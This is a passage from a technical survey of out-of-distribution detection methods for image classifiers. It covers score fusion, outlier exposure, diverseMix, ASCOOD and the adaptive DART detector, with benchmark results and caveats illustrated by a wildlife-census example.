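Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used an example like the first row of that table to argue against adding scores. Their method needs no OOD examples. It first converts each score to a p-value, roughly the share of a separate set of ID images that score at least as high. It then sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the input if, for any i, the i-th one is at most

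α · i / (K · C)

α is the permitted false-alarm rate, and C is a correction that accounts for dependence between scores and for the limited number of ID images. With 11 scores, α = 10% and the conservative correction discussed in the paper, one unusual score is enough to reject an image only if at most about 0.15% of ID images score as high. Every added score makes this requirement stricter, so a useless score reduces detection.

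For a CIFAR-10 classifier, one study combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers, energy, and Gram scores, which measure whether correlations between features stay within the range seen in training. At a 10% false-alarm rate on a ResNet-34, the combination detected 97.03% to 98.00% of the inputs in each of four OOD datasets, compared with 73.21% to 81.16% for energy alone. On a DenseNet, the combination detected 94.57% to 97.78%, compared with 42.40% to 96.89% for energy alone. Leaving out the Gram scores on the DenseNet would have improved detection slightly on three datasets and reduced it slightly on the fourth.

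A newer method takes the smallest p-value across different networks. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted density models to the features of three pretrained networks, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The networks had clearly different strengths:

| Network | House numbers (SVHN) | New classes (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
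|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.7 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| DINOv2 | 85.9 | 96.3 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 98.1 |

These figures are for the version of each model that uses standardised features. The combination scored at least 94 on all three datasets and on a set of textures, again without using OOD examples.

Bhuyan also predicted these strengths from ID data. The first check measured how strongly each of six density models reacted to blurred and noisy ID images, and it correctly ranked the models by how well they detected corrupted CIFAR-10. The test images have similar corruptions, which makes this agreement less impressive. The second check measured how much of the variation in likelihood came from class differences. Its results had a rank correlation of 0.77 with detection of CIFAR-100.

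He proves that the smallest p-value detects at least as many OOD inputs as the best single network at the same cut-off. But the combination can raise more false alarms at that cut-off. With three independent p-values and a cut-off of 0.05, about 14% of ID inputs would have at least one p-value below it. Lowering the cut-off to about 0.017 brings false alarms back to 5%, but the proof then no longer guarantees that the combination detects as many OOD inputs as the best network does at 0.05.

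### Joint ranks, votes and quantiles

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) compares four rules for combining scores, drawn from a set of 28. The first takes a majority vote of the scores' accept-or-reject decisions, with every threshold set to the same false-alarm rate. The second and third estimate an input's joint rank across the scores, one by counting ID images and the other by fitting a copula, a function that describes how the scores depend on one another. The fourth matches ID images to points on nested spheres, so that an image's sphere indicates how far out its combination of scores lies.

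An input's joint rank can never be higher than its rank on any one score, which is a weakness when sources are mixed. In the example with two independent scores, the threshold for 5% false alarms is 0.70, so the detector accepts any input below the 70th percentile on either score, however extreme the other score is. Joint rank therefore suits scores that all tend to rise together, rather than scores that each detect a different kind of unfamiliar input.

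All four rules learn from ID data alone, but the researchers used OOD data to decide which scores to combine. Using copulas and their most extensive search, they raised AUROC on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100 from 86.6 for the best single score to 90.7, but AUROC didn't change on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. They chose the scores on one half of each OOD benchmark and tested them on the other half, so these gains may not carry over to a new source. When they used images from other datasets to choose the scores, many combinations still gave a better balance of near-OOD and far-OOD results than any single score. Combining more than four scores brought almost no further improvement.

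### Train a classifier on the scores

If OOD examples are available, a second classifier can learn how to combine the scores. In *COOD* (2024), Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 19 measures. Their task was similar to the wildlife census and used a classifier for 972 kinds of vertebrates found in Norway. The table shows the share of OOD images detected when the system rejects 1% of correctly classified ID images.

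| OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates not found in Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| Norwegian plants, insects and other non-vertebrates | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet pictures without organisms | 55.3% | 94.6% |

On a larger set of 8,142 species, detection of the ImageNet pictures rose from 54.3% to 83.3%. A threshold that rejects so few in-distribution images is realistic for a census, where most photographs show known species.

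However, the training and test images came from the same OOD datasets, and Lee and Kang's hold-out results suggest that part of such a gain disappears on an unseen source. The figure for foreign vertebrates also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points because it comes from only 230 test images. A developer who already has several kinds of OOD data could still use this method after a leave-one-source-out test.

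### Ensembles since 2025

In *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Rakotoarivony (2025) multiplied several scores together, after adjusting unusual feature values for some of them. Compared with the best single method, this lowered average FPR95 over four OOD sets for ImageNet from 33.19% to 27.57% on a convolutional network, and from 27.14% to 26.14% on a vision transformer. Adding another softmax-based score raised the transformer's figure to 29.77%, and two other additions made little difference.

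The method needs no OOD examples for fitting, but the paper evaluated its two settings on the test sets. Changing the settings within a reasonable range altered AUROC by less than two points. One of the four test sets, Places, is contaminated, so an ideal detector should have an FPR95 of at least 57% on it. The ensemble's FPR95 values there are 45.03% and 46.71%, so part of its success may come from rejecting known objects.

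The paper also offers a proof that combining scores helps, but the proof concerns the gap between the average ID score and the average OOD score. A larger gap doesn't imply a better AUROC, because doubling every score doubles the gap without changing the order of any two images.

*COOkeD* combines whole classifiers, including CLIP used without any training on the known classes. It averages their class probabilities and uses the entropy of the result, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, as the score. The averaging itself needs no OOD examples. Averaging before computing the score exposes disagreement between classifiers. If one classifier assigns 95% to fox and 5% to deer, and another assigns the reverse, both look confident, with an entropy of 0.20 each. The averaged probabilities are 50% each, with an entropy of 0.69. Averaging the classifiers' separate softmax scores hides the disagreement, and this option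 gave the worst results in the paper's comparison.

Adding more scores doesn't always improve detection. In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025), a likelihood-ratio test beat standard ways of combining p-values, but some extra scores still reduced performance. *CORE* (2026) points out that scores computed from the same feature vector tend to get worse together when those features are flawed. This applies even to scores that look different, such as Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance.

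Adding a score that uses new information seems to help more than adding another version of an existing score. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) added one signal, based on a subspace of the features, to 18 detectors on seven networks. Near-OOD AUROC improved in every combination, and the average gain was larger than from adding an existing detector. Performance on far-OOD data fell by a limited amount.

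*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines the energy score with measures of how easily an altered image crosses into another class and how consistent the classifier's output is when the image is transformed. The combination, calibrated on in-distribution data, had the best average AUROC of 15 post-hoc methods under adversarial shift on ImageNet-scale networks. The attacks weren't tailored to the detector, so the result doesn't show that it would resist someone trying to evade it.

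### The best score depends on how the network was trained

A set of scores that works well on one network may work poorly on another. On BROAD's transformer, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance had the best average of any single score, but on the ResNet-50 it was third from the bottom. When Guille-Escuret and colleagues used the transformer's eight scores on the ResNet-50, the ensemble's average was 71.93, the same as SHE's, so the gain from combining scores disappeared.

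These two networks differ in design, but differences in training alone can have a similar effect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks, nearly all with the same design, that were trained on ImageNet in different ways. The eight OOD datasets ranged from classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial images.

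The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and method explained 21%, far more than either alone. Without the near-OOD datasets, on which every method struggled, the pairing explained 33%.

SCALE, which rescales features before computing energy, had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15. However, its results varied widely, and its performance on the standard network was close to its best. Methods like SCALE and ReAct rely on the size of feature values, which training techniques such as blending pairs of images change. The Gram score ranked second, at 6.54, and was more consistent. Its average AUROC was only 1.74 points lower than its AUROC on the standard network.

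Improving the classifier's accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Across these networks, OOD detection improved with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.19%, then declined slightly. Vaze and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between accuracy and OOD detection in 2021, but it was across splits of small datasets.

Scores also differ in how they treat known images that the classifier gets wrong:

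| Score | AUROC against correctly labelled ID images | AUROC against mislabelled ID images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| Gram | 89.67 | 89.66 |

The softmax score is often as high for a mislabelled fox as for an unknown animal. This is useful if a person checks every rejected photograph, because they can correct the label. If rejected photographs are discarded, the Gram score is safer, because it doesn't reject difficult photographs of known species more often than easy ones.

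The study covers only one network design, apart from a small check on transformers, and some methods were tuned using OOD data. It is still strong evidence against copying a ranking from a benchmark.

### Choose scores for a deployment

For a system like the wildlife census, the following steps use these results without assuming that any one score is best:

1. List the kinds of unfamiliar input the system might receive, and decide which ones it should reject. If it must accept a blurred fox, a score that reacts strongly to blur will cause false alarms. In that case, include blurred foxes in the ID data used for fitting and calibration.

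2. Start with about four scores that use different information, such as energy, last-layer Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, and Gram scores from several layers. If the network had heavy augmentation or regularisation, be cautious about SCALE and ReAct. Add a second pretrained network only if the extra computation is affordable.

3. Compute the scores on ID images from the actual classifier, and drop one of any pair that ranks the images almost identically. Repeat this whenever the classifier is retrained.

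4. Make test images from known species. Blur them, add noise, generate artificial ones, and find or compose pictures with two species. These show which kinds of shift each score misses, but they can't show how well it detects new species. That requires photographs of species missing from the training set.

5. Choose the rule to match the scores' behaviour. Use separate tests if each source triggers a different score. If some sources push a score unusually low, a Gaussian mixture is better. A sum of standardised scores is enough when they usually rise together. Consider a trained combination only with several OOD sources and a leave-one-source-out test.

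6. Compare the result with each single score, source by source, at the same false-alarm rate. Keep the combination if it improves the worst important source without losing too much on the common ones. If one cheap score does nearly as well, as SHE did on BROAD's ResNet-50, use that score alone.

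## Train with varied examples of unfamiliar data

Combining scores leaves the classifier unchanged. Outlier exposure changes it by training it on known images together with auxiliary OOD images, such as photographs from the web. For one ID image x with label y and one auxiliary image x′, *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives a loss equivalent to

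loss = −log p_y(x) − β · (1/K) · Σⱼ log pⱼ(x′)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second term, weighted by β, is smallest when the model gives each of the K known classes the same probability, 1/K, for the auxiliary image.

The wildlife census has 200 classes, so the second term has a minimum of log 200 = 5.30 when β = 1. If the classifier is 90% sure that a picture of bark is a fox and spreads the rest evenly, the term is 7.56. Its gradient with respect to logit j is pⱼ(x′) − 1/K, which is 0.895 for fox and about −0.0045 for every other species, so training mainly pushes the fox logit down. The ordinary softmax score then rises for bark.

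*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease images, describes the goal as learning cues that also work on OOD inputs absent from training. It compares this approach with adding an "unknown" class, which disrupted the features of an already fine-tuned network. Another variant penalises ID images with energy scores above one limit and outliers with scores below another.

### Why a few kinds of outlier are not enough

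The loss does not directly constrain the network's output on images unlike the auxiliary ones. If every auxiliary image shows bark or cloth, the network can satisfy the second term by detecting repetitive texture, and it may still label a new species with confidence.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with points in a plane. Three Gaussian clouds are the known classes, and the outliers come from a mixture of Gaussians placed away from them. A network trained without outliers fails to detect unfamiliar points. A network trained with outliers from 10 components detects some of them but overfits to the regions those outliers cover. Detection improves with 1,000 components.

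Directions are harder to cover in a high-dimensional feature space than in a plane. In a plane, ten evenly spaced directions leave no new direction more than 18° from the nearest one. In 512 dimensions, a typical size for a small network's features, a random direction is about 86° from the nearest of ten other random directions, and about 82° from the nearest of 1,000. Outlier exposure therefore depends on real sources sharing directions. Lee and Kang's average angle of about 65° in raw features suggests that they do to some extent.

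Variety mattered more than quantity when Yao and colleagues reduced the auxiliary set for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Detection changed little when they cut the set from about 1.28 million images to a tenth of that but kept all 1,000 classes. Every method did clearly worse when they kept the smaller number of images but used only 100 classes.

### Mix images to get new outliers

Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), a method from 2023, blends an ID image with an auxiliary one, pixel by pixel, and blends their target probabilities in the same proportion. If an image is 70% fox and 30% bark, the target assigns 70% to fox and spreads the other 30% evenly over all the classes. This trains the network to become gradually less confident as images go from known to unfamiliar.

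Yao and colleagues' method, diverseMix, blends two outliers instead:

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  λ ~ Beta(αsᵢ, αsⱼ)

sᵢ = exp(−uᵢ/T) / (exp(−uᵢ/T) + exp(−uⱼ/T))

Here uᵢ is the score that the current network gives outlier i, and α and T are constants. The average value of λ is sᵢ, so the outlier that looks more like familiar data usually gets more weight. Training has already raised the scores of outliers similar to those already used, so a low score suggests a kind of outlier that the network hasn't learned yet.

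On CIFAR, with α = 4 and T = 10, when the energy scores of two outliers differ by 5, the more familiar one gets an average weight of 62%. On ImageNet, the method uses softmax scores and T = 0.1. Two outliers with top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 hardly blend, because the first gets an average weight of 99.8%.

### What the error bound assumes

Yao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the detector's error after deployment. Most of its terms are standard, such as the error on the training data and the complexity of the network, but one depends on the variety of the outliers. Several rules may make the fewest possible errors on the training mixture of ID data and outliers, and this term is the largest share of inputs after deployment on which any of them disagrees with an ideal detector. Adding new classes of outlier can eliminate some of these rules but can't add any, so the term can't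 increase.

The argument assumes that all the outliers are truly OOD, that one rule can be optimal for every kind of outlier, and that training comes close to finding an optimal rule. To extend the argument to blended images, the paper assumes that a blend of outliers from two classes belongs to neither class if neither image dominates. This assumption doesn't rule out a blend that is ID. For example, if two outliers lie at +4 and −4 on a line and the ID data is centred on 0, an even blend lands in the middle of the ID data. This is less likely with photographs, because blends of them usually look like double exposures, but the proof holds only if it never happens.

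The theorem allows the two bounds to be equal, and a lower upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error, so the evidence for diverseMix has to come from its experiments.

### Results on near and far sources

For CIFAR, the auxiliary data came from a shrunken copy of ImageNet. The table gives the plain average of FPR95 over six OOD sources, which Yao and colleagues scored separately rather than in a pooled test.

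| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 58.98% | 80.30% |
| Outlier exposure | 9.66% | 19.54% |
| MixOE | 14.54% | 27.71% |
| Energy loss, unmixed outliers | 5.43% | 16.30% |
| Energy loss, ordinary random mixing | 4.00% | 12.56% |
| diverseMix | 1.92% | 8.51% |

On CIFAR, diverseMix uses the energy loss, so it is most fairly compared with other results that use that loss. On CIFAR-100, its error is roughly half that of training on unmixed outliers. The paper reports two different results for random colour changes on CIFAR-100, 24.36% and 14.47%, so it is unclear whether altering outliers without changing their content also helps.

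The CIFAR-100 average of 8.51% combines 26.55% on Places with almost 0% on two other sources. A pool drawn equally from all six sources would give the same average, but if Places supplied 60% of the pool and the other five sources split the rest equally, the figure would be 17.9%.

A larger test used 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and took its outliers from the other 800. The near sources were SSB Hard and NINCO, and the far sources were iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. These results are also averages of separate scores. AUROC is in percent from here on.

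| Training | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 70.35% | 54.51% | 82.75 | 88.81 |
| Outlier exposure | 59.12% | 54.95% | 86.86 | 90.51 |
| MixOE | 68.43% | 50.51% | 83.42 | 90.62 |
| diverseMix | 59.81% | 48.58% | 86.36 | 91.35 |

Outlier exposure accepts fewer near-OOD images but no fewer far-OOD ones, while MixOE accepts fewer far-OOD images but only slightly fewer near-OOD ones. diverseMix achieves most of both reductions but still accepts nearly half of the far-OOD images.

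### Make outliers from ID images

Auxiliary images may not show the small differences between a new species and a known one. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that training one classifier to handle many kinds of outlier can also lower its accuracy on known classes. Making outliers from the in-distribution data avoids the need to collect auxiliary images.

Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, introduced ASCOOD to handle three kinds of unfamiliar input together. Spurious OOD inputs show a new object against a familiar background. Fine-grained ones closely resemble a known class, and conventional ones differ in both object and background. For each training image, ASCOOD does the following:

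1. Compute how much each pixel affects the logit of the correct class.
2. Keep the pixels with the largest effects, which probably belong to the object.
3. Change them strongly in the direction that raises this logit. This destroys the object but leaves most of the background intact.
4. Train the network to classify the original image and to give the altered one equal probabilities for all classes.

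The altered image is a hard example because the network becomes more confident in the original class even though the object is gone. ASCOOD also standardises each feature vector, which fixes its length and limits overconfidence.

Regmi compared the methods on fine-grained inputs for aircraft and car classifiers, and on spurious inputs for Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) and CelebA (faces). The table gives AUROC because Regmi's FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected and so isn't comparable with the figures above.

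| Training | Aircraft | Cars | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 80.53 | 87.12 | 77.18 | 82.53 |
| Outlier exposure | 82.86 | 85.60 | 92.63 | 70.24 |
| MixOE | 83.47 | 90.19 | 88.09 | 74.31 |
| ASCOOD | 89.75 | 91.86 | 97.40 | 86.50 |

The comparison favours ASCOOD because the two methods that need auxiliary data had only one auxiliary dataset per classifier. They used scenes for the aircraft and car classifiers, and cars for the bird and face classifiers. On faces, both methods did worse than a network trained without outliers, so a badly chosen auxiliary dataset can make results worse.

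ASCOOD also works on far sources. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID data, it averaged 94.02 AUROC on iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, compared with 88.80 for softmax and 90.35 for Dream-OOD, which generates outliers with a diffusion model. Its lead over Dream-OOD was much smaller on the near source SSB Hard (83.91 to 83.30).

Much of the result depends on the direction of the pixel change. Changing pixels to lower the correct class's logit instead of raising it reduced AUROC from 89.75 to 83.64 on aircraft and from 91.86 to 86.27 on cars.

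### Keep auxiliary data away from the test sources

If auxiliary data come from a test source, the network can learn to recognise that source, and the result no longer measures how well it detects new ones. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) uses a strict rule to prevent this. Its benchmark has 158 datasets, including heart signals, sounds and body movements. Each dataset in turn serves as the ID data, while datasets with the same type of signal are near-OOD and the rest are far-OOD.

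A model tested on near sources may train only on far ones, and vice versa. Leaving out only the test dataset would be a weaker test, because the collection includes several sets of hand gestures recorded with the same model of game controller, and a network could learn the device from one set and recognise it in another.

The table shows FPR95 for Lunardi and colleagues' method, which pushes the features of outliers away from those of ID data. UCR is a collection of single-channel recordings, and most UEA recordings have several channels.

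| Auxiliary data | UCR near | UCR far | UEA near | UEA far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.91% | 2.12% | 6.05% | 3.30% |
| Opposite group | 12.56% | 1.90% | 4.94% | 4.21% |
| Opposite group with MixOE | 12.54% | 1.92% | 4.88% | 3.03% |

On the far UEA sources, training on the smaller and less varied near group made detection worse, and MixOE more than reversed the decline. The harm was limited to the signal types the paper groups as "other", for which FPR95 rose from 1.32% to 5.55%. FPR95 fell slightly for each of the five types reported separately.

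Training outliers and test images can show the same objects even when their datasets have different names and class lists. In the ImageNet-200 test above, the training outliers came from 800 ImageNet classes, and one near-OOD test source was SSB Hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues estimate that 41.6% of SSB Hard images show objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If those objects are spread evenly over the classes, about a third of SSB Hard images show something the network saw as an outlier in training. NINCO excludes such objects, so a separate result for it would show how much of the near-OOD gain remains without this overlap.

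### The advantage shrinks on larger benchmarks

Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure raised average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 94.38 to 98.58 for a CIFAR-10 classifier that used its largest logit as the score. They then trained larger networks with outliers from Places or YFCC15M, a collection of web photographs. The table shows AUROC averaged over the Easy and Hard unknown classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

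| Known classes | No outliers | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.7 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| Birds | 83.8 | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| Cars | 88.1 | 84.9 | 77.7 |
| Aircraft | 86.6 | 83.8 | 70.4 |

Outlier exposure helped in only one of the eight comparisons, which was on ImageNet. Known objects in the auxiliary images are unlikely to fully explain this, because Places has many images of ImageNet objects. Wang and colleagues found that detection got worse as the auxiliary images became less similar to the OOD test images, and they attribute the results to this. The 300,000 random images they used for CIFAR-10 happened to be similar to its usual test sources.

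Other results also show that the gain depends on the source. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of new classes from most sources, but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than 10%. In Lunardi and colleagues' benchmark, standard outlier exposure with the softmax score wrongly accepted 76.06% of near-OOD inputs on UEA, while an ordinary network accepted 62.54%.

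Variety in the auxiliary data probably helps only if it includes something close to the sources that will appear. Defenders of the method blame poor results on auxiliary data with too little variety. The diverseMix results support this, since mixing the same 800 classes improved far-OOD detection. But web photographs gave worse results than Places for all four sets of known classes, even though they cover far more subjects.

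Such data can be hard to get. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of machine faults, which are too rare to provide many varied recordings, and argues that detectors should use whatever outliers are available, even if there are only a few.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested RecOE, a newer variant of outlier exposure, with 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 as outliers. Compared with standard outlier exposure, RecOE improved FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57% but worsened AUROC from 85.78 to 80.78.

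### Choose the auxiliary data

For the wildlife census, these results suggest the following steps:

1. Collect many kinds of outlier with a modest number of images each. A hundred images of each of 1,000 kinds are probably more useful than 10,000 of each of ten.

2. Include kinds close to what the cameras may meet, such as species from neighbouring regions. Web photographs alone are a poor substitute.

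3. Take some outliers from the census's own cameras, such as empty frames, people and vehicles. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that networks tend to overfit to differences between datasets when all the outliers come from another one. Unlabelled photographs from the running system can also help, if the developers can separate the known species from the rest.

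4. Remove images that show known species. Yao and colleagues relied on random cropping to cut known objects out of their CIFAR outliers, but a crop can still contain most of a fox.

5. If some species nearly always appear against the same background, add outliers made from ID images by destroying the animal and keeping the scene.

6. Set whole sources aside for tuning and testing before training starts.

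### Check whether the model has overfitted to its outliers

The most direct check compares new images of the auxiliary kinds with images from the reserved sources. If the network rejects nearly all of the first group but does no better than an ordinary classifier on the second, it has learned to recognize the kinds of outliers it trained on, not unfamiliar images in general. Lee and Kang measured the same inflation for fitted scores, but here each repetition requires retraining the whole network. Developers should make the comparison separately for each source.

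Developers can also train with a quarter, half and all of the kinds of auxiliary images, keeping the total number of images the same. If detection of the reserved sources still improves when going from half to all of the kinds, more kinds would probably help. If it stops improving earlier, the extra kinds add little, and the developers need outliers closer to the reserved sources.

Resizing and compressing ID photographs in the same way as the auxiliary images tests whether the network relies on file format or image size. If it does not, the photographs' scores should barely change. Accuracy on known species also needs checking in fog, at night and with a new camera, because Li and colleagues' network lost accuracy under changed conditions.

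If outlier exposure improves detection of some important sources but worsens it for others, developers can also keep the ordinary classifier and test each network's score separately. Running both networks doubles the computation.

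## Use unlabelled incoming data when it contains several new sources

Outlier exposure relies on guessing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Once deployed, a system receives the actual unfamiliar inputs, unlabelled and mixed with known ones, and an adaptive detector can learn from them.

It also learns how the known inputs look now, which matters when conditions change. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, the paper on the adaptive detector DART, reports how such a change affects the last-layer Mahalanobis score, which keeps measuring distances from the means of clean training images. For ImageNet and a RegNetY network, the score's average AUROC over five OOD datasets fell from 80.57 to 26.25, far worse than guessing, when severe noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions were added to both the ID and OOD images (AUROC is in percent throughout this section).

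Using the true labels, the researchers found a single direction in feature space that still separated ID from OOD inputs well in the same degraded images. DART tries to find that direction without labels. It assumes that OOD inputs within a short period resemble one another because they come from the same environment.

### How DART adapts

DART does not change the network's weights and needs no training data once it is running. For each of several layers, it keeps two prototypes, which are average feature vectors, one for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs.

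For the first batch, DART computes the ordinary softmax score of every input and uses Otsu's method to pick a threshold. This method tries every way of cutting the scores into a low and a high group, and chooses the cut that maximises

w₀ · w₁ · (m₀ − m₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the batch and m₀ and m₁ are their mean scores. Inputs below the cut get a provisional ID label and the rest a provisional OOD label. The mean features of the two groups are the first prototypes, p_ID and p_OOD.

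From the second batch on, DART scores an input with features z by its relative distance to the prototypes:

score = ‖z − p_ID‖ / (‖z − p_ID‖ + ‖z − p_OOD‖)

An input at distance 6 from the ID prototype and 2 from the OOD prototype scores 0.75, and one halfway between them scores 0.5. DART applies Otsu's method to these scores to get new provisional labels, drops inputs unusually far from their assigned prototype, and averages the rest of each group. It then moves each prototype towards its new average p̂:

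p ← α · p + (1 − α) · p̂

The constant α controls how slowly the prototypes move. In two single-source tests, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 changed AUROC by less than one point.

Wrong provisional labels can make the ID and OOD prototypes trade places, and later updates then keep them swapped. To correct this, DART computes a reference mean every few batches from the inputs that softmax scores classify as ID. It swaps the prototypes back if the ID prototype is more than twice as far from this mean as the OOD prototype and also less similar to it in direction. This correction raised average AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 74.33 to 77.69. It can't fix an OOD prototype that averages several dissimilar sources.

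The final score is the average over layers, because different kinds of corruption affect different layers. With textures as the OOD source for CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of AUROC across 15 kinds of corruption was 16.6 points for the average and 25.8 for the best single layer. The averaged score's AUROC therefore still depends a lot on the kind of corruption.

### Two sources work, five do not

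The researchers also filled each batch with OOD images from two datasets, and in one case from all five. The network may have been either the ResNet-50 or the RegNetY, so the table gives a prediction for each, calculated by averaging the single-source AUROCs. The five-source predictions assume that each dataset supplied an equal share of the OOD images.

| OOD sources in each batch | Predicted, ResNet-50 | Predicted, RegNetY | DART, mixed |
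|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O and Places | 94.57 | 98.07 | 94.45 |
| Places and SUN | 92.54 | 93.59 | 91.15 |
| SUN and Textures | 95.28 | 94.61 | 94.80 |
| All five | 95.23 | 96.13 | 68.08 |

With two sources, the loss from mixing was at most 1.4 points with the ResNet-50 and at most 3.6 with the RegNetY. On every pair, DART also had the best result of the eight methods tested. It wrongly accepted 19% to 26% of OOD images, while the others each accepted at least 34%.

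With five sources, the loss is 27 or 28 points, and adapting is worse than not adapting. The softmax score's AUROC on its hardest source is 75.42 on the ResNet-50 and 83.02 on the RegNetY, and its AUROC on a mixture of the sources can't be lower than that. Plain softmax would therefore have beaten DART's 68.08 on either network, whatever the proportions.

One possible cause of the collapse is that the sources' directions cancel, as in the earlier example with means at +4 and −4, but a rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. If each source alone gave an AUROC of 95.2 and all of them lay at right angles to each other, the axis between the true means would give 88 for two sources and 77 for five. DART did better than that with two and worse with five, so either some of the five sources point in opposing directions or something else also failed.

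The provisional labels are the other likely cause. Otsu's method always makes two groups, even when the scores form three. Suppose half the inputs in a batch are ID and score 0.2, a quarter come from source A and score 0.4, and a quarter come from source B and score 0.9. Cutting between the ID inputs and A gives a between-class variance of 0.051, while cutting between A and B gives 0.075. Otsu's method uses the cut with the higher variance, so it labels all of A as ID, and a third of the inputs used for the new ID prototype are really OOD. If either source had arrived alone, the labels would have been correct.

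Scoring the five-source mixture with prototypes computed from the true labels would distinguish between these explanations. If detection recovers, errors in the provisional labels caused the failure. If it doesn't, two averages can't describe the data even when the labels are correct.

### Is a five-source batch realistic?

The researchers reply that such extreme mixing is rare in practice because a real environment limits what can appear. That is plausible for one camera whose images are processed in order, but much less plausible for a server that collects uploads from many places. A batch of 200 photographs for the wildlife census could easily contain new species, hikers, vehicles, empty frames and generated pictures.

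The five-source mixture is also fairly mild, since it contains only ordinary photographs and two of its datasets, Places and SUN, both show scenes. A photo-sharing site would receive a wider range of images in any minute. The results for two and five sources don't show where the decline starts, so three sources may or may not be safe.

Developers can make the assumption more realistic by keeping separate prototypes for each camera and filling each batch with consecutive images from that camera. However, each camera supplies few OOD images. If 2% of its images are OOD, a batch of 200 contains about four, too few for a reliable average.

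Mixed conditions seem to harm detection less than mixed sources do. DART's AUROC was still 92.70 when each batch contained images with all 15 kinds of corruption.

### When new sources are rare or arrive in turn

The main tests use batches that are half ID and half OOD. Another test varies the share of ID images, using the ResNet-50 and iNaturalist as the only OOD source. The stabilised version in the table starts with five such half-ID, half-OOD batches and then updates its prototypes slowly, with α = 0.95.

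| Share of ID images | DART | DART, stabilised | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.46 | – | 91.68 |
| 80% | 93.88 | – | 91.68 |
| 90% | 70.31 | 96.21 | 91.68 |
| 95% | – | 95.34 | 91.68 |
| 99% | – | 89.20 | 91.68 |

The softmax column repeats one figure because the ratio doesn't affect a fixed score's AUROC. At 90% ID, the normal version of DART has a far lower AUROC than softmax. At 99%, the stabilised version has a slightly lower AUROC than softmax but a better FPR95, at 30% against 37%.

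Otsu's method probably contributes to this failure too. Suppose ID scores follow N(0,1) and OOD scores follow N(3,1). If half the batch is OOD, the cut falls at 1.5, and about 7% of the provisional OOD group is ID. If only a tenth is OOD, the cut falls at about 0.75, and two thirds of the group is ID. With no OOD inputs, the cut falls at the ID mean, and half of the ID photographs are treated as OOD examples.

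The stabilised version avoids a bad start but needs five batches that are known to be half OOD. The OOD examples in them come from sources already collected, so the first OOD prototype represents old sources and has to move when a new one appears.

How fast the OOD prototype moves depends on α. Ignoring labelling errors, an old prototype's weight falls to 10% after about 4 batches with α = 0.5, 22 with α = 0.9 and 45 with α = 0.95. A high α protects the prototype when OOD inputs are scarce, but also makes it slow to follow a change of source. DART's AUROC fluctuated only modestly when one OOD dataset abruptly replaced another in a stream where the ID images stayed the same. However, each segment contained a single source, so the OOD prototype never had to represent two sources for long.

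### The axis may separate datasets instead of objects

An adaptive detector learns whatever separates the two groups in the data it receives, and in a benchmark this may be a difference in how the files were prepared. On the ResNet-50, DART performed better on severely corrupted images than on clean ones, although corruption should make a new scene harder to recognise. AUROC on Places rose from 89.31 with clean images to 99.34 with corrupted ones. SUN and iNaturalist also rose, to above 99.5.

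An estimated 59.5% of Places images show a known ImageNet object, so DART can't have reached 99.34 by detecting unfamiliar objects alone. Differences in typical backgrounds, image size or compression could also have helped. Photos of a new species taken by the census's own cameras would have fewer of these differences.

Adapting can also do worse than a fixed score when there is only one new source and the images are clean. On a Swin transformer trained on CIFAR-100, DART had an AUROC of 64.13 on Places, compared with 79.17 for softmax and 83.16 for energy.

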